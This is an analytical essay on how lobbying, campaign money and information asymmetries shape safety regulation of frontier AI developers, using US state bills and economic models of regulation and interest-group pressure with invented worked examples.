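# Political Pressure and the Feasibility of Safety-Optimal Oversight of AI Developers

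## What safety-optimal oversight means and who presses on it

Governments have begun to write safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, but the final rules can be much weaker than the ones their sponsors drafted. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to tell the state about any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since a thief could remove the safeguards well before anyone was harmed. The governor signed the bill that December on condition that the sponsors rewrite it along the lines of California's law. San Francisco Public Press reported that the new wording requires a company to report a theft only if the theft has led to death or injury.

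The sponsors still disagreed with the governor about what was safe. "We could not get them to see our point of view," said state senator Andrew Gounardes, who accepted the change as a compromise. So which rules for AI developers can lawmakers adopt, enforce and keep despite opposition from the people affected, and how far do those rules fall short of the best ones?

### The best scheme and the possible one

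An oversight scheme is a set of duties on developers, together with the means of checking and enforcing them. Safety-optimal oversight is the scheme that gives the greatest net benefit from reduced harm, given what the overseer can observe and leaving politics aside. It need not be the strictest scheme, because testing and delay have drawbacks and a duty that nobody can check may not improve safety at all.

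A scheme is politically feasible if the people who decide can adopt it, enforce it and keep it in force, given what they stand to gain or lose. It can fail at any of those stages. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stronger safety bill than the one he later signed. Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024, then postponed it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

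People also dispute which scheme is safety-optimal, because they disagree about the size of the risk and the value of speed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly for the pace of AI. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), opponents of regulation point to the internet's growth under light rules in the 1990s, while advocates of precaution point to the consequences of leaving social media alone for two decades.

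Estimates of the value of speed depend heavily on who makes them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, estimates that blocking state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, which Carvão and colleagues explain through the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can steer a technology while it is young but cannot foresee its effects, and once the effects are clear, it is hard to change course.

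A scheme is safety-optimal only relative to some belief about risk and speed. The term is still useful, because people who think the risk is small and people who think it is large will favour different schemes, but both can ask how far politics has moved the rules from the scheme they favour, and neither group gains from an audit in which the auditor hides what it finds.

### Three hurdles

A regulator knows less than the developer it oversees. It cannot see into a training run unless the company shows it, and the developer may not know what it has built either, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues stress. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, which examines what outcomes rules can bring about when people hold private information and act in their own interest. A rule is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting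 truthfully and following the rule. The regulator usually has to reward honesty, because a developer whose safeguards are cheap can otherwise claim they are expensive and win a lighter duty. The developer's information rent is what it gains because the regulator does not know its true costs or risks.

The deciders also answer to interest groups, which are organised sets of people or firms that spend money, votes or effort to change policy. These groups keep pressing after a bill becomes law. Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence leads a regulator to serve the industry against the public interest, and it can happen to inspectors too. This risk motivates the search for a collusion-proof rule, under which an inspector gains nothing by hiding evidence for the firm it inspects.

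Time also creates a commitment problem for governments and developers, because they cannot bind themselves now to an act that they will later prefer not to carry out. A government may threaten to halt a dangerous model but no longer want to once the model earns billions and half the civil service uses it. A developer may promise to pause but later prefer to keep up with its rivals.

### What an overseer can require

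The main instruments make very different demands on whoever has to run them.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Tell the state about failures, thefts or harm by a deadline | Define an incident, and notice a firm that stays silent |
| Published safety plans | Set out how it will find and manage severe risks | Tell a serious plan from an empty one, and check that the firm follows it |
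| Independent audits | Open its records and systems to outside examiners | Keep the examiners honest when the firm pays them |
| Pre-deployment tests | Test a model for dangerous abilities before release | Know which tests matter, and act on a bad result |
| Training rules | Meet requirements on how it may train a model, such as a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before a large training run | Judge a model that does not exist yet |
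| Licences | Get permission before it trains or releases a model | Refuse, and hold to the refusal against a firm with much to lose |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its model causes | Trace the harm to the model in court, and find a defendant able to pay |

Liability works after the harm, while most of the other instruments work mainly before it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts this contrast first among the choices facing a legislator. Incident reporting gives early warning if near misses count as incidents, but only records damage if they do not, which is why a few words about stolen weights mattered so much in New York. Government can also delegate much of the work. In a regulatory market, it licenses private regulators, and each developer chooses and pays one of them.

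The oversight measures that require the least of the overseer also seem to be the easiest to agree on. Both the large developers and the safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, according to a California congressman quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A power to stop a release seems harder to agree on. The New York governor's redraft of the RAISE Act kept public disclosures but dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm, according to a source quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

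### Who presses, and for what

AI developers differ in how they respond to proposed oversight. San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53, though it still spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal rules. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman then decided against a second gift of the same size after massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Industry lobby groups also differ. According to sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, New York's tech association preferred some of the RAISE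 Act's wording to California's.

The industry does broadly want one rulebook. The usual route is pre-emption, a federal law that blocks state laws on the same matter. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate that his real aim was a consistent national standard.

Investors have pressed hard for light rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm backs Leading the Future, gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But some venture firms and startups supported the original RAISE Act, so investors are divided too.

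Export controls are the rules that most affect chip makers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. Cloud firms, which rent out computing power, have a similar stake because export controls can lose them customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

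Governments press for national advantage. American politicians often describe AI as a race that one country will win, and Carvão and colleagues observe that caution can then look unpatriotic. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. But the same concern for national advantage has led members of both parties to call for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

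On the other side, safety advocates tend to want more than the current bills offer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one group's complaint that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Privacy groups want Congress to match the strongest state protections. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) mentions labour unions in describing opposition to the same draft, but there is little evidence of what unions want from safety rules in particular. Curl and Rozenshtein recall that Hollywood writers feared for their livelihoods when they went on strike over AI.

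Voters are the largest group, and by late 2026 they were worried about AI. Two-thirds said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

Pressure can therefore push towards stricter rules as well as laxer ones. Public First, which funds candidates who favour tighter oversight, says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Its donors include Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, NDTV Profit reported. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on AI safety, would have blocked stricter state laws. Some weeks after the elections, its Democratic co-author published an outline that would let those laws stand.

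But stricter oversight is not always closer to safety-optimal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Carvão and colleagues cite, argued that politics leads regulators to overreact to vivid risks and neglect others. For example, a city that blocks a data centre has probably done little to make any AI model safer.

### Why the few organise more easily than the many

Large groups such as voters often lose despite their numbers, and Olson (1965) explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. A better law benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it, and no single contribution is likely to decide the outcome, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they agree unanimously about the goal, unless somebody compels them or rewards them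 separately for taking part.

Suppose a change in the law is worth V in total to a group of n members who benefit equally, and the campaign to win it costs c. A member gains by paying for the whole campaign only if V/n is greater than c. Take invented figures of $100 million for V and $1 million for c. If the group is two firms, each stands to gain $50 million, and either would pay. If it is a million people, each stands to gain $100, and nobody will. Two firms can also agree to share the cost because they watch each other closely, while a million people won't because no one notices whether anyone else has contributed.

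A large group can still organise if it has what Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls selective incentives: rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer insurance and referrals. Consumers and the unemployed lack such incentives. The people whom a future AI accident would hurt would find it even harder to organise, because they do not know that they will be the victims.

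Even a small group shares the burden unevenly, and the member with the most at stake may pay for the whole effort while the others contribute nothing. For example, a young AI company that gave nothing to Leading the Future would benefit from lighter rules as much as the donors would.

Oliver and Marwell (1988) dispute that size is a handicap. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, they argue that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that very large constituencies in the United States, such as women, have produced much bigger social movements than small ones. A protest needs only some minimum number of committed people, and a large population is more likely to contain them. The money behind AI safety in 2026 fits both this argument and Olson's rather well, because much of it came from a few rich donors who cared enough to fund the public's interest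 on their own. One of them runs a company that the rules would govern.

Voting also takes much less effort than campaigning. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. But a federal law needs both chambers, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who does not veto it, so opponents can stop or dilute a bill far more easily than its advocates can pass it. As long as federal law places few duties on AI developers, those obstacles favour whoever wants fewer rules. If Congress passed a strict law, the same obstacles would make it hard to repeal or weaken.

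## The rules a regulator would choose without political pressure

To tell how far politics has moved a rule, we need to know which rule a regulator would have chosen without political pressure. Economists usually work this out by imagining a benevolent regulator, one that wants only the greatest net benefit for the public. This regulator keeps every promise it makes, and its only limitation is that it does not know how much safety costs each developer.

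### Why it is enough to ask

A regulator could try to find out a developer's costs in many ways, such as negotiating, auctioning permits, or demanding a long safety plan and judging the developer by it. Because of the revelation principle, the regulator doesn't need to compare all these procedures. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that any outcome some procedure produces when everyone acts in their own interest can also be produced by a direct procedure, in which the parties report what they know and do best by telling the truth.

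Suppose that under some elaborate procedure, a low-cost developer would submit plan A and receive a strict standard, while a high-cost developer would submit plan B and receive a lenient one. The regulator could instead ask each developer about its costs and give each answer the result that the matching plan would have produced. The low-cost developer could have submitted plan B under the original procedure but preferred plan A, so it has nothing to gain from lying about its costs. A regulator looking for the best rule can therefore ignore every rule that rewards lying.

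The regulator can therefore choose only rules that are incentive compatible. The rules must also meet a participation constraint, under which no developer may do worse by taking part than by staying out. For an AI company, staying out might mean dropping a product or moving abroad.

Truth-telling is one stable outcome of such a rule, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that there may be other, worse ones. The rule also cannot make a developer reveal what the developer does not know, such as a dangerous ability that nobody has found yet.

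### What honesty costs the regulator

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied this method to a monopoly whose prices and subsidies a regulator controls. They let both depend on the cost the firm reports and looked for the policy with the greatest expected welfare, among those under which the firm never makes a loss and never gains from a false report. The same reasoning applies when the regulator sets a safety standard instead of a price. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends the model to product quality and finds that the regulator accepts lower quality when it cannot see the firm's costs.

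An invented example shows why. The regulator sets a safety level s, which avoids harm worth 12s. Reaching that level costs the developer θs², so each further unit of safety costs more than the last. A low-cost developer has a θ of 1 and a high-cost developer a θ of 2, and the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. All amounts are in billions of dollars. The figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for real companies.

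Suppose first that the regulator can see θ. It wants 12s − θs² to be as large as possible. An extra unit of safety is worth 12 and costs about 2θs, so the regulator raises the standard until 12 = 2θs, which gives s = 6/θ. The standard is 6 for a low-cost developer and 3 for a high-cost one. The regulator pays each developer exactly its costs, which are 36 and 18 respectively. The net benefit is 72 − 36 = 36 with a low-cost developer and 36 − 18 = 18 with a high-cost one, or 27 on average.

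If the regulator cannot see θ and offers the same two deals, a low-cost developer will claim to have high costs, because an honest report would leave it with no profit. It will then receive 18 for reaching level 3, which costs it only 9, and make a profit of 9.

To prevent this, the regulator has to write the deals differently. Let s₁ and r₁ be the standard and the rent for a low-cost developer, and s₂ and r₂ those for a high-cost one. Each payment covers the developer's reported cost plus its rent. The constraints are then:

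- Both developers take part only if r₁ ≥ 0 and r₂ ≥ 0.
- A low-cost developer posing as a high-cost one receives 2s₂² + r₂ and spends only s₂². It reports honestly only if r₁ ≥ r₂ + s₂².
- A high-cost developer posing as a low-cost one receives s₁² + r₁ and spends 2s₁². It reports honestly only if r₂ ≥ r₁ − s₁².

The regulator counts each dollar of rent as a dollar lost, since the public pays it and gets no safety in return. It therefore keeps rents as low as the constraints allow, which means r₂ = 0 and r₁ = s₂². The last constraint then holds as long as s₂ is no higher than s₁. A low-cost developer's rent thus depends only on the standard for a high-cost developer, because it could lie about its costs and take the high-cost developer's deal.

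With these rents, the expected net benefit is

½(12s₁ − s₁² − s₂²) + ½(12s₂ − 2s₂²) = ½(12s₁ − s₁²) + ½(12s₂ − 3s₂²).

The part with s₁ is still largest at s₁ = 6. The part with s₂ is largest where 12 = 6s₂, so the standard for a high-cost developer falls from 3 to 2.

| Case | Standard | Harm avoided | Developer's cost | Payment | Rent | Net benefit after rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator sees θ, low cost | 6 | 72 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
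| Regulator sees θ, high cost | 3 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Regulator cannot see θ, low cost | 6 | 72 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 32 |
| Regulator cannot see θ, high cost | 2 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

The average falls from 27 to 24. Two of the three billion lost are rent, which the regulator pays half the time. The other billion comes from the weaker standard, which lowers the net benefit from a high-cost developer by 2, also half the time. If the regulator had kept the standard at 3, it would have had to pay a low-cost developer a rent of 9, and the average would have been 22.5. If it had offered every developer the best single standard with a single payment, the average would have been 18.

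Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, put Baron and Myerson's result in a form that makes the trade-off easy to see. The regulator acts as though the high-cost firm's costs were higher than they really are, and this inflated figure is called the virtual cost. If φ is the chance that the developer has low costs and α is the value the regulator puts on a dollar of its profit, the virtual θ in the example is

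2 + (1 − α) × φ/(1 − φ).

If the regulator thinks low and high costs are equally likely and places no value on the developer's profit, the virtual θ is 3 and the standard is 6/3 = 2. If it thought low costs were 80% likely, the virtual θ would be 6 and the standard would drop to 1. If it cared as much about the developer's profit as about public money, the standard would return to 3 and the rent would rise to 9.

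Even without political pressure, a regulator would set a lower standard for a company that says safety is expensive, knowing that the standard is too low for a company whose safety costs really are high. A lenient standard for some developers therefore does not prove that anyone lobbied for it.

### When the regulator can see more

In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1986 model, the regulator can see a firm's final costs but not how much effort the firm made to keep them down. An AI regulator would be in this position if it could see from a developer's accounts that $8 billion had been spent on safeguards, but could not tell whether $4 billion would have been enough. Laffont and Tirole's solution, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) describes it, is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts, so that its choice makes up for what the regulator does not know.

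Armstrong and Sappington show that the regulator in this model no longer needs to distort the price. Instead, it tolerates inefficiently high costs at the less capable firm, because this gives the more capable firm less reason to pose as less capable. The more capable firm operates at the efficient cost and still earns a rent.

The problem can disappear if a low-cost developer has cheap safeguards only because it has already spent heavily on a safety team, and the regulator knows how the two costs are related. A developer that exaggerates the cost of its safeguards must then also understate what it spent on the team. In the example, if a low-cost developer's fixed costs are between $9 billion and $36 billion higher than a high-cost developer's, neither gains from lying, and the regulator can set the standards at 6 and 3 without paying any rent. Armstrong and Sappington call these countervailing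 incentives. However, it is doubtful that any regulator knows how fixed and running costs are related in AI safety.

### What a transfer could be in AI policy

The menu in the example would cost the government $24 billion on average. A transfer could be cash, but it could also be a tax credit for security spending, access to public computing power, a government contract, faster approval, or protection from some lawsuits. Developers can also make transfers to the government, through fees or fines. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) points out that legal and administrative barriers can act like a tax.

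These substitutes are worse than money. A delay hurts the developer without raising money for the public. Protection from lawsuits rewards the developer at the expense of whoever its model harms, and gives the developer less reason to be careful.

Regulators can also limit a company's activity. The Nobel Prize's page *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* gives the example of pollution, where companies often know better than the government what it costs to cut emissions. If a company claims high costs, the regulator must keep its activity low, or every company will make the same claim. An AI regulator could likewise allow lighter safeguards only for a smaller model or a limited release. A developer that could easily afford strong safeguards would then lose business by claiming that it couldn't.

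Without any transfer or limit of this kind, the regulator cannot tell the two developers apart, because both would report whatever brings the lower standard. It has to set one standard and leave the developers to bear the cost. Amador and Bagwell stress that transfers may be limited in realistic settings. In the example, the best single standard is 4, and the harm avoided minus the developer's cost averages 24. The menu averages 26 on the same measure, before subtracting the rent. A plain mandate is thus a decent second choice here, as long as a high-cost developer can bear the $32 billion cost and does not leave.

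Liability is even better in theory, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model did would choose level 6 or level 3 by itself, and the regulator would not need to know θ. But the harms that most worry safety advocates could exceed the value of everything a company owns, in which case it could not pay for them in full.

### Which rules developers cannot game

The example assumes that the regulator can measure the safety level directly and knows the odds that a developer has low costs. In practice, it would probably lack both kinds of knowledge. Recent models of AI regulation drop one assumption or the other.

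*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that cannot look inside a model and sees only its results on a limited number of tests. The provider knows how its model tends to perform. To enter the market, it pays a fee and picks a licence from a menu, and each licence caps the price of the service according to the test results. The regulator wants providers whose models break the rule to stay out because they expect to lose money on every licence, and providers whose models meet the rule to find at least one licence profitable.

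Their main theorem states that such a menu exists if and only if the set of failing systems, each described by the pattern of results it tends to produce, is closed and convex. The set is convex if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing, and it is closed, roughly, if it includes its borderline cases.

Mixtures matter because a provider can pass a safety rule by combining models that each fail it. Under an invented rule, a system must score at least 80 on each of two safety tests. Model A scores 70 and 100, and model B scores 100 and 70, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random will average 85 on both tests and pass, without improving either model. The regulator cannot design licences that exclude A, B and their mixture without also excluding a single model that scores 85 on both tests. A provider's expected profit from a licence with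 the mixture is the average of its expected profits with A and with B, so if every licence loses money for both models, it loses money for the mixture too. It then also loses money for the single model, because that model's results look the same as the mixture's.

This is a problem for checklists, a common form of safety rule. Each item may be enforceable by itself, but a system fails the checklist if it fails any item, and the resulting set of failing systems is usually not convex. Singh and colleagues offer two solutions. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing systems as failing, which excludes some good ones, or it can replace the checklist with a single measure, such as a weighted average of the scores. But under a rule that required an average of 80, models A and B would both qualify for a license despite their weak spots, because each averages 85.

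In a simulation, Singh and colleagues let a provider mix three forbidden patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence, while one that tested against all mixtures of the patterns did not. They also tested licences on a standard set of bird photographs, in which most waterbirds appear against water, so a poorly trained model learns to rely on the background. The provider whose training method guarded against this shortcut earned a licence worth the maximum of 250. The provider with the ordinary model could not recover its entry fee of 15.

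The bird test is very different from a test of whether a system helps with weapons. The theorem also assumes that providers know their own systems and care about expected profit, that one provider's prospects don't depend on what another does, and that the regulator can cap prices. Most importantly, it assumes that the test results are a fair sample of how the system behaves in use, so the scheme would fail if a model behaved better under test than in the world. Under this scheme, the regulator also can't enforce duties that have no detectable effect on a model's behaviour, which would include many training rules.

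Also, mixing may not always be cheating. If the tests measure average accuracy, users of the mixture do get a service that scores 85. This argument is weaker for severe harms, because a system that is dangerous on half its queries is still dangerous.

### Rules for a regulator that learns slowly

A regulator may also have no idea how likely each possibility is. For this case, Guo and Shmaya (2025) revisit Baron and Myerson's monopoly problem and look for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances. Koh and Sanguanmoo take a similar approach to new technology, where the regulator does not know what the developer will discover or how soon.

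In the model, a developer advances a technology in irreversible steps, for example by training its models with more and more computing power. As it proceeds, it learns privately whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The developer and the regulator start with the same beliefs, but the developer is always willing to go further than the regulator would on the same evidence, perhaps because others would bear part of the harm. The regulator announces in advance what the developer will owe at each level of development. It judges each payment schedule by the worst outcome that any course of learning could produce.

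The main theorem is that a simple schedule gives the best guarantee. The developer pays a fixed fee to begin and nothing after that, and development has a hard cap. The cap is the level of development that maximizes the combined expected payoff of the developer and the regulator, given their initial beliefs. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by developing up to the cap without learning anything.

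Since further steps are free until the cap, the developer stops as soon as bad news makes it want to, and the more cautious regulator will also want it to stop then. The cap stops a developer that is confident enough in the technology's safety to continue, but not confident enough to satisfy the public. Suppose, again with invented figures, that continuing brings the developer a gain of $10 billion if the technology is safe and a loss of $10 billion if it is harmful, while the public would gain $10 billion or lose $90 billion. The developer will continue if it thinks safety is more than 50% likely, but the public would want that probability to be above 90%. At 70%, the developer expects to gain $4 billion and the public expects to lose $20 billion.

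The proof uses the case in which the developer learns nothing. Because that case is always possible, no schedule can guarantee the regulator more than it would get in that case, and the fee and cap together deliver exactly that amount. Under this policy, any learning can only help the regulator. A developer that stops early does so when the regulator would want it to, and the initial beliefs already account for the good and bad surprises among developers that reach the cap.

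Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that under a broad class of schedules without a cap, including a steady tax on development, the worst course of learning is one in which no disaster occurs and the developer grows just confident enough to continue. In some of their examples, the public's losses then have no limit. People may come to trust AI systems in a worryingly similar way, because those systems have not yet caused a catastrophe.

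If the regulator learns too, it should move the cap, but only in response to what it has learnt itself. It cannot safely raise the cap on the developer's word, since a mildly hopeful developer would make the same claims as one with strong evidence. The drawback is that the cap will sometimes stop a project that both sides would want to continue if they shared what they knew. A regulator with good information about how learning is likely to proceed might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee so that fewer such projects are stopped.

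Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their scheme to regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new products under supervision and within limits. For the most capable AI models, a closer match might be a rule that forbids training runs above a certain size until the regulator is satisfied. In both cases, the regulator must be able to measure how far development has gone and stop it. The model also assumes that payments cannot depend on whether the technology later proves harmful. Allowing limited penalties for later harm reduces the conflict between developer and regulator but does not eliminate it.

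### What the benchmark takes for granted

All these results assume that the regulator and its inspectors are honest. In the example, a low-cost developer could use part of its $4 billion rent to bribe an inspector to stay quiet.

They also assume the regulator has a budget. Baron and Myerson's regulator has to pay a developer more than its safeguards cost, which would be hard to defend to taxpayers if the developer were one of the richest companies in the world. In the two AI models, the regulator collects the fees, but it still needs staff and equipment good enough to test a system or measure a training run. The regulator also makes an offer that the firm can only accept or refuse. Armstrong and Sappington say economists assume this more for convenience than for realism.

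The regulator must also keep its promises after the developer has chosen a standard. A developer that chooses the standard of 6 reveals that its costs are low, and the regulator would then like to take back the $4 billion. If the developer chooses the standard of 2 instead, the regulator learns that its costs are high and would like to raise the standard to 3. A developer that expects either change has no reason to reveal its costs.

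Finally, nobody in these models tries to change the rules. Developers only choose among the deals on offer, although they have a lot of money at stake. For example, if the standard for high-cost developers rose from 2 to 3, a low-cost developer's rent would rise from $4 billion to $9 billion.

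## How lobbying and campaign money move the rules lawmakers adopt

Developers and safety advocates try to change the rules. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled regulation as something organised groups get from politicians in return for votes and money. The numerical example from the previous section can show how such a trade would affect a safety standard.

### Theories of political pressure

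Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or support prices. The industry offers votes and campaign funds in return. As evidence, Stigler compared American states' limits on truck weight in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks competed less with railways.

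Even so, an industry rarely gets everything it wants, and Peltzman (1976) explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. A politician who weakens a rule gains support from the industry but loses support from the people it protects. The politician stops where a further concession would lose as much support as it won. That point depends on how many voters are paying attention. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. With AI ranked that low, a politician could weaken an AI law without risking many votes.

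*A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) examines how groups compete. A bad rule usually takes more from the losers than it gives the winners, and the gap widens as the rule gets worse. In the example, each one-unit cut in a low-cost developer's safety standard costs the public $12 billion in added harm. The cut from 6 to 5 saves the developer $11 billion, but the cut from 3 to 2 saves it only $5 billion. Becker concluded that competition between groups tends to limit waste, but a group that organises badly can still lose to one with less at stake.

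### The price of a weaker standard

Grossman and Helpman (1994) turned these ideas into a model that gives exact answers. They wrote *Protection for Sale* about tariffs, but the method suits any policy that a government can set higher or lower. Each group tells the government in advance how much it will contribute for each possible policy. The government then picks the policy that maximises

a × welfare + contributions,

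where a is the weight it puts on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A contribution can be anything lawmakers value, including campaign ads or the prospect of a job.

This example uses the same invented figures as before, in billions of dollars, with only a low-cost developer. This time the law only sets a standard, and the developer pays for its own safeguards. Welfare is the harm avoided minus that cost, or 12s − s². Without lobbying, the government would choose s = 6.

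Now suppose the developer lobbies and nobody else does. It is willing to contribute up to a dollar for each dollar it saves, so the government ends up choosing the standard that maximises

a(12s − s²) − s².

An extra unit of safety adds 12a − 2as to the first part and subtracts 2s from the second. The gain equals the loss when s = 6a/(1 + a).

If a = 1, the standard falls from 6 to 3. Welfare drops from 36 to 27, so the developer has to contribute 9 for the government to accept the change. The developer's costs fall from 36 to 9, a saving of 27, which leaves it 18 better off after the contribution. Harm to the public rises by 36.

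| Weight on welfare (a) | Standard | Contribution | Developer's saving | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 15.75 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 3.24 | 6.84 | 0.36 |

The size of a contribution is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does. A government with an a of 0.5 gives up more safety for a smaller contribution than one with an a of 1.

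In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade barriers and estimated that a is large, meaning that the government cared many times more about welfare than about contributions. If a were 50, the standard in the example would be about 5.9, and lobbying would hardly matter. But their estimate relies on the model being right about how money works, and money can also work in ways the model leaves out, such as by helping donors get meetings with officials. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this with an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political group asked congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew this.

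### Pressure from both sides

Suppose that safety advocates lobby too, on behalf of a share α of the harm. Each unit of safety is then worth 12α to them, and the standard becomes

s = 6(a + α)/(1 + a).

If α = 1, the standard returns to 6 whatever the value of a. Contributors now represent every cost and every benefit, so a government guided by contributions sets the same standard as one that cares only about welfare.

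With a = 1, the developer would contribute $36 billion and the advocates $18 billion, if each side offers exactly what a change in the standard is worth to it. Together they would spend $54 billion to get the same standard the government would have chosen without lobbying. Yet each side would be worse off if it alone stopped contributing. Without the developer's money, the advocates would push the standard up to 12, which would cost the developer $144 billion. Without the advocates' money, the standard would fall to 3.

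For AI safety, α is probably far below 1. Large groups find it hard to organise, for the reasons Olson gave, and unborn people can't contribute. A severe accident could also hurt foreigners, but American law bars them from giving to election campaigns. If a = 1 and advocates represent a tenth of the harm, the standard is only 3.3.

A few rich donors can raise α by paying on behalf of everyone else, but then the standard depends on what those donors believe. If they overestimate the harm by 50% and spend accordingly, α is effectively 1.5 and the standard rises to 7.5, which is too strict.

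### When a company wants strict rules

A company may also want a strict standard because its competitors cannot meet it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) named this pattern after two groups that supported American laws banning alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups with a single law.

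Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, warns that AI safety rules are open to regulatory capture. R Street, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case. It compares safety advocates, who are often sincere, to the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and the largest AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from those bans. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have no lobbyists. The large companies know more about AI than lawmakers do, so they can influence details such as which developers a law covers. They also have a motive to do so, because the lead in AI keeps changing hands and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

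The model can include a bootlegger. Suppose each unit of safety also brings the developer $20 billion of business from rivals that can't meet the standard and don't lobby. With a = 1, the standard rises to 8, and the developer contributes $4 billion and gains $12 billion. If each unit brought in only $12 billion of business, the standard would be exactly 6. A selfish motive for supporting a rule therefore doesn't show that the rule is too strict. R Street goes too far in claiming that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied alone, because the advocates' share of the harm also affects the outcome.

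People disagree about whether Anthropic is such a bootlegger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He noted that Anthropic had supported a threshold in California's SB 53 that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because they are among its most important customers.

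The threshold is a good answer to the charge about startups. Anthropic's main American rivals, such as Google and Meta, can easily afford to publish safety plans, so SB 53 is unlikely to drive them out of the market either. The suspicion is more plausible for export controls, which Anthropic supports and which hold back its Chinese competitors. But there are also security arguments for those controls, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influences the company's position.

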